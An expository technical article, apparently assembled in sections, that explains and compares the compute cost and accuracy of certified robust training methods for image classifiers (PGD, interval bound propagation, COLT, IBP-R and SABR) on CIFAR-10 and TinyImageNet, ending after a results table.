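# The compute cost of certified training that combines adversarial attacks with bound propagation

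## Attacks, interval bounds and the cost of one training step

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to score each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but a change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can give a wrong class the highest score. Certified training is a family of methods for producing classifiers whose resistance to these perturbations can be proved by a program after training. In the hybrid branch of this family, the training loss combines an adversarial attack, which searches for a harmful perturbation, with bound propagation, which computes limits on the effect any perturbation could have. Both take computing time at every training step.

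The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. Researchers write it as a fraction of the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value move up or down by at most two steps. All the values can change at once, independently of each other. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the allowed inputs fill a 3,072-dimensional box centred on the original image. The box has 2^3072 corners, so it is impossible to check every point.

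Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a trained network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's prediction stays correct under every perturbation within the radius. Many papers also report adversarial accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly under a strong attack. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation within the radius, so adversarial accuracy can overstate robustness, while certified accuracy can only understate it.

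### The worst-case loss and what stands in for it

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated robust training as the same task with an opponent inside it:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

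Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, point out that computing it exactly is as hard as verifying the network, which is an NP-hard problem: every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Training needs this number for every image in every step, so it has to make do with a substitute, and the two usual substitutes err in opposite directions:

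attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

The left inequality holds because an attack returns one allowed input, and that input's loss cannot exceed the maximum loss over all allowed inputs.

For each wrong class i, let the margin mᵢ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, equals log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), so it rises whenever any margin falls. Bound propagation gives a lower bound on each margin that holds for every allowed input, that is, everywhere in the box. Substituting these lower bounds into the formula therefore gives a loss at least as high as that of any input in the box. It may be much higher, because it combines the worst case for each wrong class, and the input that most favours "cat" over the correct class may not be the one that most favours "truck".

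### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point in the box. A forward pass runs the perturbed image through the network and gives the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values, in other words which way to nudge each value to make the loss larger. The attack moves every value by a fixed step size s in that direction and clips whatever has left the box:

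δ ← clip(δ + s · sign(gradient), −ε, ε)

PGD repeats this for a set number of steps. Some training set-ups also use restarts, which rerun the whole attack from other random points, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. PGD training then updates the weights as usual, using the perturbed image in place of the clean one.

A single-step attack, known as FGSM, takes one such step. It needs much less compute, but training with it can fail depending on the starting point and step size, which matters for any method that relies on it. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a radius of 8/255. When the step started from the unperturbed image, the trained network classified 0.00% of test images correctly under a strong PGD attack. Starting from a random point raised that to 44.01%, and a slightly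 longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. At a step of 16/255, it fell back to 0.00%.

PGD may fall short of the true maximum loss, and how far short is partly an empirical question. A low attack loss is therefore evidence of robustness, sometimes strong evidence, but not proof. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a case where PGD missed a successful perturbation. On a small network for handwritten digits, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the answer "eight", but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that made the network answer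 "two".

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, drops the search. It passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r:

new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

The second line uses the absolute values of the weights because every input may deviate in whichever direction moves the output furthest. The ReLUs between the linear layers are functions that replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. The loss uses the lower bound on the output for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Combining the last linear layer with the margin calculation makes the result somewhat tighter.

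*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark study of certified training, illustrates the procedure with a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose inputs both lie in [−1, 1]. Each input has centre 0 and radius 1, so their sum has centre 0 and radius 2, which is the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again. With a few additions, IBP proves that y is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

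An attack that tries to minimize y on the same network can fail to find the minimum. If it starts at (0.5, 0.5), it follows the gradient to (1, 1), where y reaches its true minimum of 0. If it starts at (−0.5, −0.2), the sum is negative, so the ReLU has zero gradient and the attack never moves, returning y = 2. Half of all random starts fail this way, which is why restarts help.

The interval in the toy example is exact, but intervals are usually too wide because IBP treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but IBP subtracts one interval [0, 2] from another and returns [−2, 2]. Such errors compound with depth. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated that with a common default choice of starting weights, a fully connected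 layer with 32,768 inputs widens the intervals about 45-fold on average.

IBP works as a training method because the network adapts to it. Minimising the bound loss favours weights that give narrow intervals, and Gowal and colleagues saw very loose initial bounds tighten during training. They found they had to start with a radius of 0 and raise it slowly to its final value, a phase that later papers call the ramp-up. Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with starting weights that keep interval widths stable, batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's values) and two extra penalty terms. This cut total training from hundreds or thousands of passes over the data to 160 or fewer, and later methods reuse the recipe.

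### Counting passes

Let T be the time of one ordinary training step on a batch of images, forward and backward pass together, and let M be the number of attack steps per training step, restarts included. Each attack step needs a forward pass to obtain the loss and a backward pass to obtain the gradient, so it costs about T. The weight update on the finished perturbation costs another T. PGD training therefore costs

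M · T + T = (M + 1)T

per step. The count leaves out random starts and clipping, which *Make Some Noise* (2022) treats as negligible beside a full pass through the network. With M = 1 it gives 2T, in line with the statement by Wong and colleagues that one epoch of FGSM training (one pass over the training data) costs as much as two ordinary ones. Restarts multiply quickly. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 Mao and colleagues use eight attack steps with three restarts, so M = 24 and the nominal cost is 25T.

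IBP has no loop. It applies each linear layer twice, once with W for the centres and once with |W| for the radii, and backpropagates through both calculations, which takes 2T in total. The centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per layer, whereas propagating the lower and upper bounds separately would take four. Including a clean-image term in the loss adds another pass, or about one more T. Gowal and colleagues used such a term, but Mao and colleagues gave it no weight in their tuned IBP runs.

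These counts are nominal, and measured times give different ratios. Gowal and colleagues timed a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, on one graphics card. An epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD. IBP therefore took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, compared with a nominal 2, or 3 with the clean-image term. PGD took 5.7 times as long, compared with a nominal 8. PGD's ratio is probably lower than the count partly because the backward pass in an attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights. The formulas predict how compute grows with M better than they predict training time in hours.

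Small differences per step still add up. Mao and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for 160 epochs, in batches of 128 images. With 50,000 training images, that is about 62,500 steps, and each additional T in the formula is added to every step.

### Three benchmark settings

Most comparisons of hybrid methods use CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200, with 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. Both have 10,000 test images, so one percentage point is 100 images. The usual network is CNN7, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call the de facto standard architecture of the field. It has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, with batch normalisation before every ReLU. It has more than 10 million weights, which is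 very small by the standards of current image models.

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 in all three settings with adversarial attacks alone and with bound propagation alone. Ordinary training, which ignores robustness, serves as the baseline. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Setting | Ordinary: natural | PGD: natural | PGD: certified | IBP: natural | IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
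| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | about 0 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | about 0 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | about 0 | 26.77 | 19.82 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD training lowers natural accuracy by only 2.6 points, and the resulting network withstands a strong attack on 72.41% of test images, but its certified accuracy is about 0. That estimate rests on the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. It reflects how hard the proofs are, and many of those images may well be robust. Neurons whose ReLU is on for some allowed inputs and off for others make verification hard, because each one can force the proof to split into two cases, and the attack loss does not directly discourage them. On MNIST, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many such neurons after IBP training as after a stronger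 variant of PGD training.

With IBP training, by contrast, the network is certifiably robust on 55.99% of the images and withstands attack on 56.10%, so the verifier leaves only about eleven images in 10,000 undecided. Even the crude interval bounds alone certify 54.22%. However, natural accuracy is 23.8 points lower than with ordinary training. Shi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to inactive neurons. A neuron that is off for every allowed input has especially tight bounds, so IBP training pushes neurons into that state, where they contribute nothing to classification. Some of the loss is also due to tuning, since Kaulen and colleagues reached 69.18% natural accuracy at the same certified accuracy, though this is still 22 points below ordinary training.

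The comparison changes at the larger radius, 8/255, where the PGD-trained network withstands attack on 35.93% of images, only slightly more than the 35.28% on which the IBP-trained network is provably robust. The PGD-trained network's natural accuracy is still 30 points higher.

The proofs behind these figures come from a complete verifier, a program that takes a trained network and an image and splits the problem into smaller and smaller cases until it proves the image robust, finds a perturbation that changes the label, or runs out of time. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Because the verifier produces the certificate after training, the certificate is sound even if the training loss falls below the worst-case loss and so isn't a valid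 bound.

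## COLT: attacking each layer inside a relaxation

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training. Its training loss need not be a valid bound. COLT first encloses everything the early layers can output for the allowed images in a simple shape called a relaxation. PGD then searches inside that shape for the point that gives the remaining layers the highest loss, and COLT trains those layers to classify that point correctly.

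A relaxation contains every output that an allowed image can produce, along with some that no image can produce. If one of these spurious points leads to a wrong answer, the relaxation cannot certify the image, even if the image is robust. PGD on the pixels never reaches these points, so ordinary adversarial training does not address them. COLT therefore searches for them inside the network.

### Zonotopes

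The relaxation in COLT is a zonotope, which is a box skewed by linear dependencies between the neurons:

x = c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₘeₘ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

Here x lists the values of a layer's neurons and c is their centre. Each eᵢ is a source of uncertainty that the neurons share, and the vector gᵢ gives how far it moves each one. The input has one eᵢ per pixel value, and the shape there is the ordinary box of radius ε. Deeper in the network, neurons that depend on the same eᵢ move together, which skews the box.

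A linear layer turns one zonotope into another with no loss of precision: multiply c and every gᵢ by W, then add the offsets b to the centre. The bounds of a single neuron are its centre plus or minus the sum of its absolute coefficients. Only a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, with bounds l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. The standard one replaces it with a sloping band, which costs one new source of uncertainty:

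ReLU(z) → λz + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The two neurons from the earlier example both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) for inputs in [−1, 1], so their difference is always 0. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so λ and μ both equal ½, and the neurons become ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ + ½e₃ and ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ + ½e₄. Subtracting them cancels the shared part and leaves ½(e₃ − e₄), which lies in [−1, 1], half the width of the interval from IBP. However, the bounds on each individual neuron are looser, at [−1, 2], while IBP gives the exact range [0, 2].

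### Training in stages

COLT trains a network of n layers in n − 1 stages. In stage 0 every layer learns and PGD attacks the pixels. Stage 1 freezes the weights of the first layer, computes a zonotope around its possible outputs, and runs PGD inside that zonotope against the layers that follow. Each later stage freezes one more layer, until only the last two still learn. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the loss for stage j in a form that amounts to this, with Cⱼ for the zonotope after layer j:

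κ · (attack loss in Cⱼ + ρⱼ · looseness of layer j + 1) + (1 − κ) · attack loss in Cⱼ₋₁

The weight κ rises from 0 to 1 during the first part of each stage, gradually moving training from the old attack to the new one. Stage 0 has no earlier attack, so it starts from the loss on the clean image. The looseness term sums −l·u over the neurons of the next layer with l < 0 < u. This product is the area of the band around the ReLU, so a lower value means a tighter relaxation and fewer neurons for the verifier to split. Since the earlier layers no longer change, the gradient of this term affects only one layer. Training also penalizes the absolute size of the weights throughout.

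PGD works in a zonotope much as it does in a box of pixel values. Every choice of the eᵢ between −1 and 1 gives a point in the zonotope, so PGD can adjust the eᵢ and clip them to that range.

The resulting loss can be higher or lower than the worst-case loss. The zonotope contains every activation an allowed image can produce, so the maximum loss inside it is at least the worst-case loss, but PGD may not find that maximum. Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, note that a lower loss on these internal attacks does not necessarily mean better certified robustness, and they see COLT's extra penalties as a way to reduce this problem.

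COLT also has many settings to tune. Each stage can have its own learning rate, ρⱼ and training radius. On CIFAR-10, the training radius was between 1.05 and 1.512 times the radius to be certified. Balunovic and Vechev tuned the settings for the first stage and then changed them from stage to stage by a fixed rule, which also needed tuning.

### What a step costs

Exact zonotopes require too much computation for training. De Palma and colleagues reran COLT at 2/255 on a five-layer network with 32,768 neurons after its first layer. If every one of those neurons' ReLUs needed a new eᵢ, the zonotope would have 35,840 terms, and the next layer's 8,192 neurons would need up to 294 million coefficients per image.

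COLT avoids storing the separate terms by estimating the bounds with random projections. A neuron's bounds depend on its coefficients only through the sum of their absolute values. COLT gives every eᵢ a random value from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The neuron's weighted sum of the eᵢ is then also a Cauchy variable, and its median absolute value equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A modest number of random draws, each sent through the layers once, can therefore replace thousands of separate terms. The median estimated from these draws can be too small, which is harmless in a training loss but unacceptable in a proof.

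The attack is easier to count. COLT uses eight PGD steps, so M = 8, and in stage j each step passes only through the layers that still learn. Let rⱼ be the share of a full pass that those layers take up. The attack and the weight update then cost (M + 1)·rⱼ·T. While κ is between 0 and 1, the previous stage's attack runs as well and adds (M + 1)·rⱼ₋₁·T. Counting the multiplications in the five-layer network gives these nominal costs per training step:

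| Stage | Layers still learning | Share of a full pass | While blending | After blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 10T | 9T |
| 1 | 4 | 92% | 17.3T | 8.3T |
| 2 | 3 | 55% | 13.3T | 5.0T |
| 3 | 2 | 18% | 6.6T | 1.6T |

These are lower limits because they leave out the random projections and the conversion of the eᵢ into neuron values at each attack step, both of which take more compute as the frozen layers get wider. An extra layer lengthens each pass and also adds a stage with its own training schedule. If all layers take the same compute and all stages last equally long, the total compute for the attacks grows roughly with the square of the depth.

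De Palma and colleagues ran Balunovic and Vechev's COLT code on one Nvidia Titan V graphics card, where training took 174,000 seconds (48 hours) at 2/255 and 44,900 seconds at 8/255. The first run used the five-layer network, and the second a four-layer network with a third as many neurons. They then rewrote COLT in the JAX framework, with a slightly different estimator for the bounds, and the times fell to 30,500 and 10,300 seconds on the same card. Their later paper, *Expressive Losses*, lists 139,000 and 34,800 seconds for COLT. The change of software thus affected training time more than most differences between training methods do, so a single training time for COLT is hard to interpret without knowing which code and card were used.

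### Accuracy, and where it fell short

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Balunovic and Vechev reported 78.4% natural and 60.5% certified accuracy, against 71.5% and 54.0% for the best competing result at the time. Both figures also exceed what Mao and colleagues later obtained from IBP alone on CNN7, which is much larger than COLT's network of about 2.1 million weights. At 8/255, COLT reached 51.7% natural accuracy but only 27.5% certified accuracy, well below IBP's 35% on CNN7. The difference in network size may explain part of that gap.

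The certified figures depended on a slow verifier. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), the group behind COLT, warns on its code page that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, and the procedure needs Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. De Palma and colleagues trained networks with their version of COLT and reached 61.88% certified accuracy at 2/255 using a newer branch-and-bound verifier. They attribute the gain over 60.5% mainly to the verifier.

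### Two ways to avoid the stages

Fan and Li's method, AdvIBP, trains the whole network at once with two losses. One comes from a single-step attack with a random start, the other from IBP. A fixed weighted sum seemed unsatisfactory to them because the two losses often compete, so they wrote an optimiser that merges the gradients. Call these g₁ and g₂. If they point less than 90 degrees apart, the update follows the line that bisects the angle between them, with the average length of their projections onto it. If they conflict, the optimiser gives one loss priority and removes from its gradient the part that would increase the other:

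g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂

The attack loss has priority when the attack is strong; otherwise the IBP loss does. Attack strength is measured by how close the attack has come to a point where the loss stops rising. The loss weights are computed from running averages of past gradients, because computing them from the current batch would bias the update.

A step takes 4T by the usual count, with one T for the attack, one for the update on the attacked image and two for IBP. Fan and Li rate the time per epoch as comparable to ordinary training. Yet *Expressive Losses* lists 528,000 seconds, more than six days, for AdvIBP on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs, the network and the hardware presumably account for much of the difference, and De Palma and colleagues caution that times from different machines give only a rough indication. AdvIBP's accuracy was modest, and plain weighted sums of the same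 two losses later did better.

IBP-R, the method that De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps COLT's attack and its looseness penalty but does without zonotopes and stages. It makes two changes:

- PGD attacks the pixels, in a box much larger than the one to be certified. For a target of 2/255 the box has a radius of 4.2/255. A network that withstands the larger attack has margins to spare, and these make the proof easier.
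- The penalty covers all layers at once and takes its bounds from IBP. For each neuron with l < 0 < u it adds −l·u/2, the area of the triangle that verifiers commonly draw around a ReLU.

The bounds therefore enter only a penalty that pushes neurons towards being always on or always off, and not the classification loss. A variant drops this penalty for any image on which the training attack succeeds, because a verifier is then unlikely to certify that image after training and tight bounds would probably not help. With eight attack steps, the nominal compute is 9T for PGD training plus 2T for IBP, or 11T.

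The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. COLT and IBP-R ran in the same framework, on the same GPU and with the same networks, so their times are comparable. The AdvIBP times come from a different setup. The IBP-R results at 8/255 are for the variant without the penalty on attacked images.

| Method | Radius | Natural | Certified | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, rewritten in JAX | 2/255 | 78.37 | 61.88 | 30,500 |
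| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.19 | 61.97 | 9,340 |
| AdvIBP | 2/255 | 59.39 | 48.34 | 528,000 |
| COLT, rewritten in JAX | 8/255 | 51.94 | 28.73 | 10,300 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 52.74 | 27.55 | 5,890 |
| AdvIBP | 8/255 | 47.14 | 33.43 | 528,000 |

At 2/255, IBP-R matches COLT to within the variation between runs and takes less than a third of the time. The time gap is narrower on the smaller network, since going from four layers to five triples COLT's training time but raises that of IBP-R by only about 60%. One would expect this if the stages and the zonotopes make COLT slow. At 8/255, COLT keeps a lead of about one point in certified accuracy. Crude interval bounds therefore provide nearly all of the benefit of zonotopes. TAPS, a descendant of COLT, keeps the idea of attacking inside the network and also uses interval bounds for the early layers.

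### Why intervals replaced tighter bounds

Part of the reason is the compute required. Many verifiers bound each neuron from below and above by linear functions of the pixel values. Like zonotopes, these functions preserve dependencies between neurons, but the compute needed to calculate them for every layer, measured in network evaluations, is proportional to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. IBP needs the equivalent of a small, fixed number of evaluations regardless of image size.

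CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, is a compromise that takes the bounds inside the network from IBP and computes linear bounds only for the output, by carrying linear functions backwards from the last layer to the pixels. In its original form, it uses a separate function for each margin between the correct class and a wrong one, so CIFAR-10 requires nine and TinyImageNet 199. Loss fusion removes this dependence on the number of classes by treating the loss as part of the network and bounding that single number directly. One linear function is multiplied by each weight matrix once as it is carried back, which adds about T to the 2T for IBP. If the software carries a lower and an upper function together, the nominal total is 4T.

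Measured overheads can be much smaller. *Expressive Losses* reports that Shi and colleagues needed 36,700 seconds for CROWN-IBP and 35,300 for IBP on TinyImageNet, a difference of 4%. The extra compute alone therefore cannot explain the preference for intervals.

The other reason is that tighter bounds often train worse networks. CROWN-IBP itself can start with linear bounds and gradually shift to plain IBP bounds during training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues tested a range of relaxations and traced the problem to two properties besides tightness. The first is continuity, which means that a small change in the network's weights should not make the bound jump. The second is sensitivity, which is how strongly the bound reacts to such changes.

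Even a single ReLU can make the lower bound jump. A common linear relaxation bounds the ReLU from below by either y = 0 or y = z, whichever gives the relaxation the smaller area. Suppose the input ranges from −1 to u, where u is very close to 1. If u is just below 1, the relaxation uses y = 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0, but if u is just above 1, it uses y = z and the lower bound drops to −1. Training follows gradients, which don't reflect this drop. The interval lower bound for the same neuron is 0 in both cases. Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying existing relaxations, and found that improving one unfavourable property often made another worse.

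Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxation alone and changed the loss surface instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them:

smoothed L(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise

Averaging turns a sudden drop into a gradual slope that gradient-based training can follow. With tight relaxations and this smoothing, Balauca and colleagues outperformed the best existing methods in many settings when every method trained the same network architecture. That result suggests the paradox comes from the optimisation rather than from tightness itself. However, smoothing adds computation to an already compute-heavy method, because averaging over k noisy copies of the weights requires calculating the tight bounds k times at every training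 step.

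## SABR: interval bounds on a small box around an attack

Interval bounds take little compute to propagate, but they are loose, partly because they have to cover the whole allowed region. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) proposed SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which uses an attack to find a part of the region where the network is likely to fail and then propagates intervals only for a small box around it. SABR trains the whole network at once rather than in stages, as COLT does.

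### One training step

The small box has radius τ = λε, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same throughout training. For an image x, a step runs as follows:

1. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed region and returns an attacked image, x_adv.
2. A projection moves the attacked image inwards just far enough for the box to fit: centre = clip(x_adv, x − (ε − τ), x + (ε − τ)).
3. IBP propagates the box from centre − τ to centre + τ and gives a lower bound on each margin.
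4. Cross-entropy on these bounds, plus a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights, gives the loss for the weight update.

Müller and colleagues use eight attack steps. The step size starts at half of ε, and they divide it by ten after the fourth step and again after the seventh.

With a radius of 2/255 and λ = 0.1, τ is 0.2 on the pixel scale, and a colour value of 100 may range from 98 to 102. If the attack pushes the value to 102, a box centred there would extend to 102.2, so the projection moves the centre to 101.8 and the box runs from 101.6 to 102. If the attack stops at 100.7, the centre stays there and the box runs from 100.5 to 100.9. The box is a tenth as wide as the allowed region in each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so it fills 10^−3072 of that region's volume.

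The earlier example of two identical neurons illustrates how much this tightens the bounds. IBP returned [−2, 2] for their difference, although the true difference is always 0. Suppose the attack ends at (1, 1) and λ is 0.1. The projected centre is (0.9, 0.9), so each input lies in [0.8, 1] and the sum lies in [1.6, 2]. The ReLU leaves this interval unchanged, and the subtraction gives [−0.4, 0.4], a fifth of the original width. If the attack had ended at (−1, −1), both neurons would output 0 everywhere in the small box, and IBP would return exactly 0.

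### A loss that can be too low

The small box always contains the attacked image, because the projection moves each value by at most τ. The allowed region in turn contains the small box. This gives

attack loss ≤ SABR loss ≤ IBP loss

and the worst-case loss lies somewhere between the same two ends. Raising λ moves SABR's loss continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss, a property it shares with MTL-IBP and related methods. Nothing guarantees that it stays above the worst-case loss.

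In the other toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), an attack that finds the minimum at (1, 1) gives the box [0.8, 1] × [0.8, 1] and the bounds [0, 0.4], whose lower end is correct for the whole region. An attack that gets stuck at (−0.5, −0.2) gives a box in which the ReLU is always off, so IBP returns y = 2, even though y falls to 0 elsewhere in the region. If y were a margin, the training loss would be far too low for this image.

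Müller and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on MNIST and used an integer-programming solver to compute the exact worst case for 100 test images. SABR's values often missed the exact worst case, but on average they were closer to it than either the IBP bounds or the result of a 50-step PGD attack.

SABR's certificates are sound even though its training loss isn't a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the verifier checks the finished network over the full region of radius ε. But the choice of verifier matters more for SABR than for IBP. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 63.61% of test images for their SABR network with branch and bound, 44.79% with CROWN-IBP's linear bounds and 12.12% with plain intervals. For their IBP network, the gap between branch and bound and plain intervals was less than two percentage points.

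### How boxes grow through the layers

Müller and colleagues explain the benefit of a small box by following its radius through the network. In a linear layer the new radius is |W| r, so if all inputs have the same radius, each neuron multiplies it by the sum of its absolute weights. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the box. Since the factors multiply across layers, the box grows exponentially with depth unless training keeps them small. In a PGD-trained CNN7, the average factor ranged from 4.6 to 40 across layers. In a SABR-trained network, it was 0.7 in the first layer and stayed below 6 through the convolutional layers, but reached 34 in the last layer.

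ReLUs behave differently, because their effect depends on where an interval sits relative to zero. Let c be the centre of a neuron's input interval and r its radius. If c is above r, the neuron is on throughout and its output has radius r. If c is below −r, the neuron is off and the output radius is 0. In between, the output interval runs from 0 to c + r, so its radius is (c + r)/2. Averaged over neurons, the output radius therefore rises with r at the rate

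slope = ½ · P(−r < c < r) + P(c > r)

and the slope itself changes at the rate

½ · [p(−r) − p(r)]

where P is the share of neurons and p the density of their centres. As r grows, neurons at −r begin to contribute while those at r begin to lose part of their interval. If the centres are symmetric around zero, the two effects cancel and a ReLU layer always halves the average radius. Shi and colleagues assumed this symmetry, which holds at the start of training. In trained networks most neurons are off, so there are more centres at −r than at r, and the output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius.

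For example, suppose three quarters of the neurons have centre −1 and one quarter have centre 1. With an input radius of 2, the average output radius is ¾ · 0.5 + ¼ · 1.5 = 0.75. With an input radius of 0.2, only the second group contributes, and the average is ¼ · 0.2 = 0.05. A box ten times smaller at the input is thus fifteen times smaller after a single ReLU layer, and later layers can increase that ratio. In SABR- and IBP-trained networks, the measured bound loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the input box. In a PGD-trained network, it grew only slightly faster than linearly, because about two thirds of the ReLUs could switch state within the region and most layers were already close to halving the radius.

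A smaller output box also changes what the network learns. Each margin bound is roughly the margin at the centre of the box minus a radius, so training can raise the bound by increasing that margin or shrinking the radius. When the radius is small, more of the gradient goes towards classifying the attacked image correctly. At 2/255, Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each loss's gradient and the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean images, where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.56 for the IBP loss and 0.81 for the SABR loss with λ = 0.05.

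On clean images, 35.9% of the SABR-trained network's ReLUs were on, compared with 36.5% after PGD training and 26.2% after IBP training. According to interval bounds, only 3.7% could switch state within the allowed region, compared with 65.5% after PGD training, so the verifier has far fewer cases to split.

### What the step costs

The M attack steps cost MT. Propagating intervals and backpropagating through them costs 2T, as in ordinary IBP, because the arithmetic is the same for a narrow interval as for a wide one. The attacked image needs no weight update of its own, since it lies in the box. The total is

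M · T + 2T = (M + 2)T

This is just one T more than PGD training with the same attack, and λ has no effect on it. With the original eight steps, SABR takes 10T against 2T for IBP, and the attack accounts for four fifths of the compute. Restarts push the share higher. Mao and colleagues ran every SABR attack three times:

| Setting | Tuned λ | Radius of small box | Steps × restarts | Nominal cost | Share of attack |
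|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.3/255 | 8 × 3 | 26T | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 10 × 3 | 32T | 94% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 | 1 × 3 | 5T | 60% |

At 2/255, their loss also includes a clean-image term, which brings the total to about 27T. By this count, SABR should take at least 13 times as long as IBP at that radius, but Mao and colleagues found that it took only about twice as long.

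### Choosing λ

SABR is adversarial training at λ = 0 and IBP at λ = 1. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and checked each on the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers of increasing precision. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose steadily as λ fell. At λ = 1 the three verifiers gave nearly the same certified accuracy. As λ decreased, certified accuracy from plain intervals dropped quickly, while certified accuracy from branch and bound first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and then fell, because they became too hard to verify. The best λ therefore depends on the verifier, and a network trained for one verifier can have low certified accuracy under another.

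It also depends on the perturbation radius. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines propagation tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the radius that layer-by-layer intervals give. A value of 1 means IBP is exact. At small radii, Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0. At 8/255 this relation no longer held, and networks were much tighter overall. Branch and bound has more difficulty with a wider region, so training has to make the network easier to verify. This fits the tuned λ values of 0.7 at 8/255 and 0.1 at 2/255. These values match those in the original paper, but the search around them was narrow, and De Palma and colleagues later obtained much better TinyImageNet results with λ = 0.01 and a stronger weight penalty.

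At 2/255, Müller and colleagues found the bounds too dominant even with λ = 0.1, so they added a second way to weaken them. Whenever a ReLU's input interval includes zero, they multiply its output interval by 0.8. An input interval of [−1, 1] then gives [0, 0.8] instead of [0, 1], and a neuron that outputs 0.9 lies outside its bounds. With this change, the loss is no longer a valid bound even for the small box. They used it only in this 2/255 setting, and Mao and colleagues kept it.

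### Original results and ablations

The table compares SABR's published results with those of Shi and colleagues for IBP, in percent.

| Setting | IBP: natural | IBP: certified | SABR: natural | SABR: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 | 52.85 | 79.24 | 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 | 34.97 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 | 17.87 | 28.85 | 20.46 |

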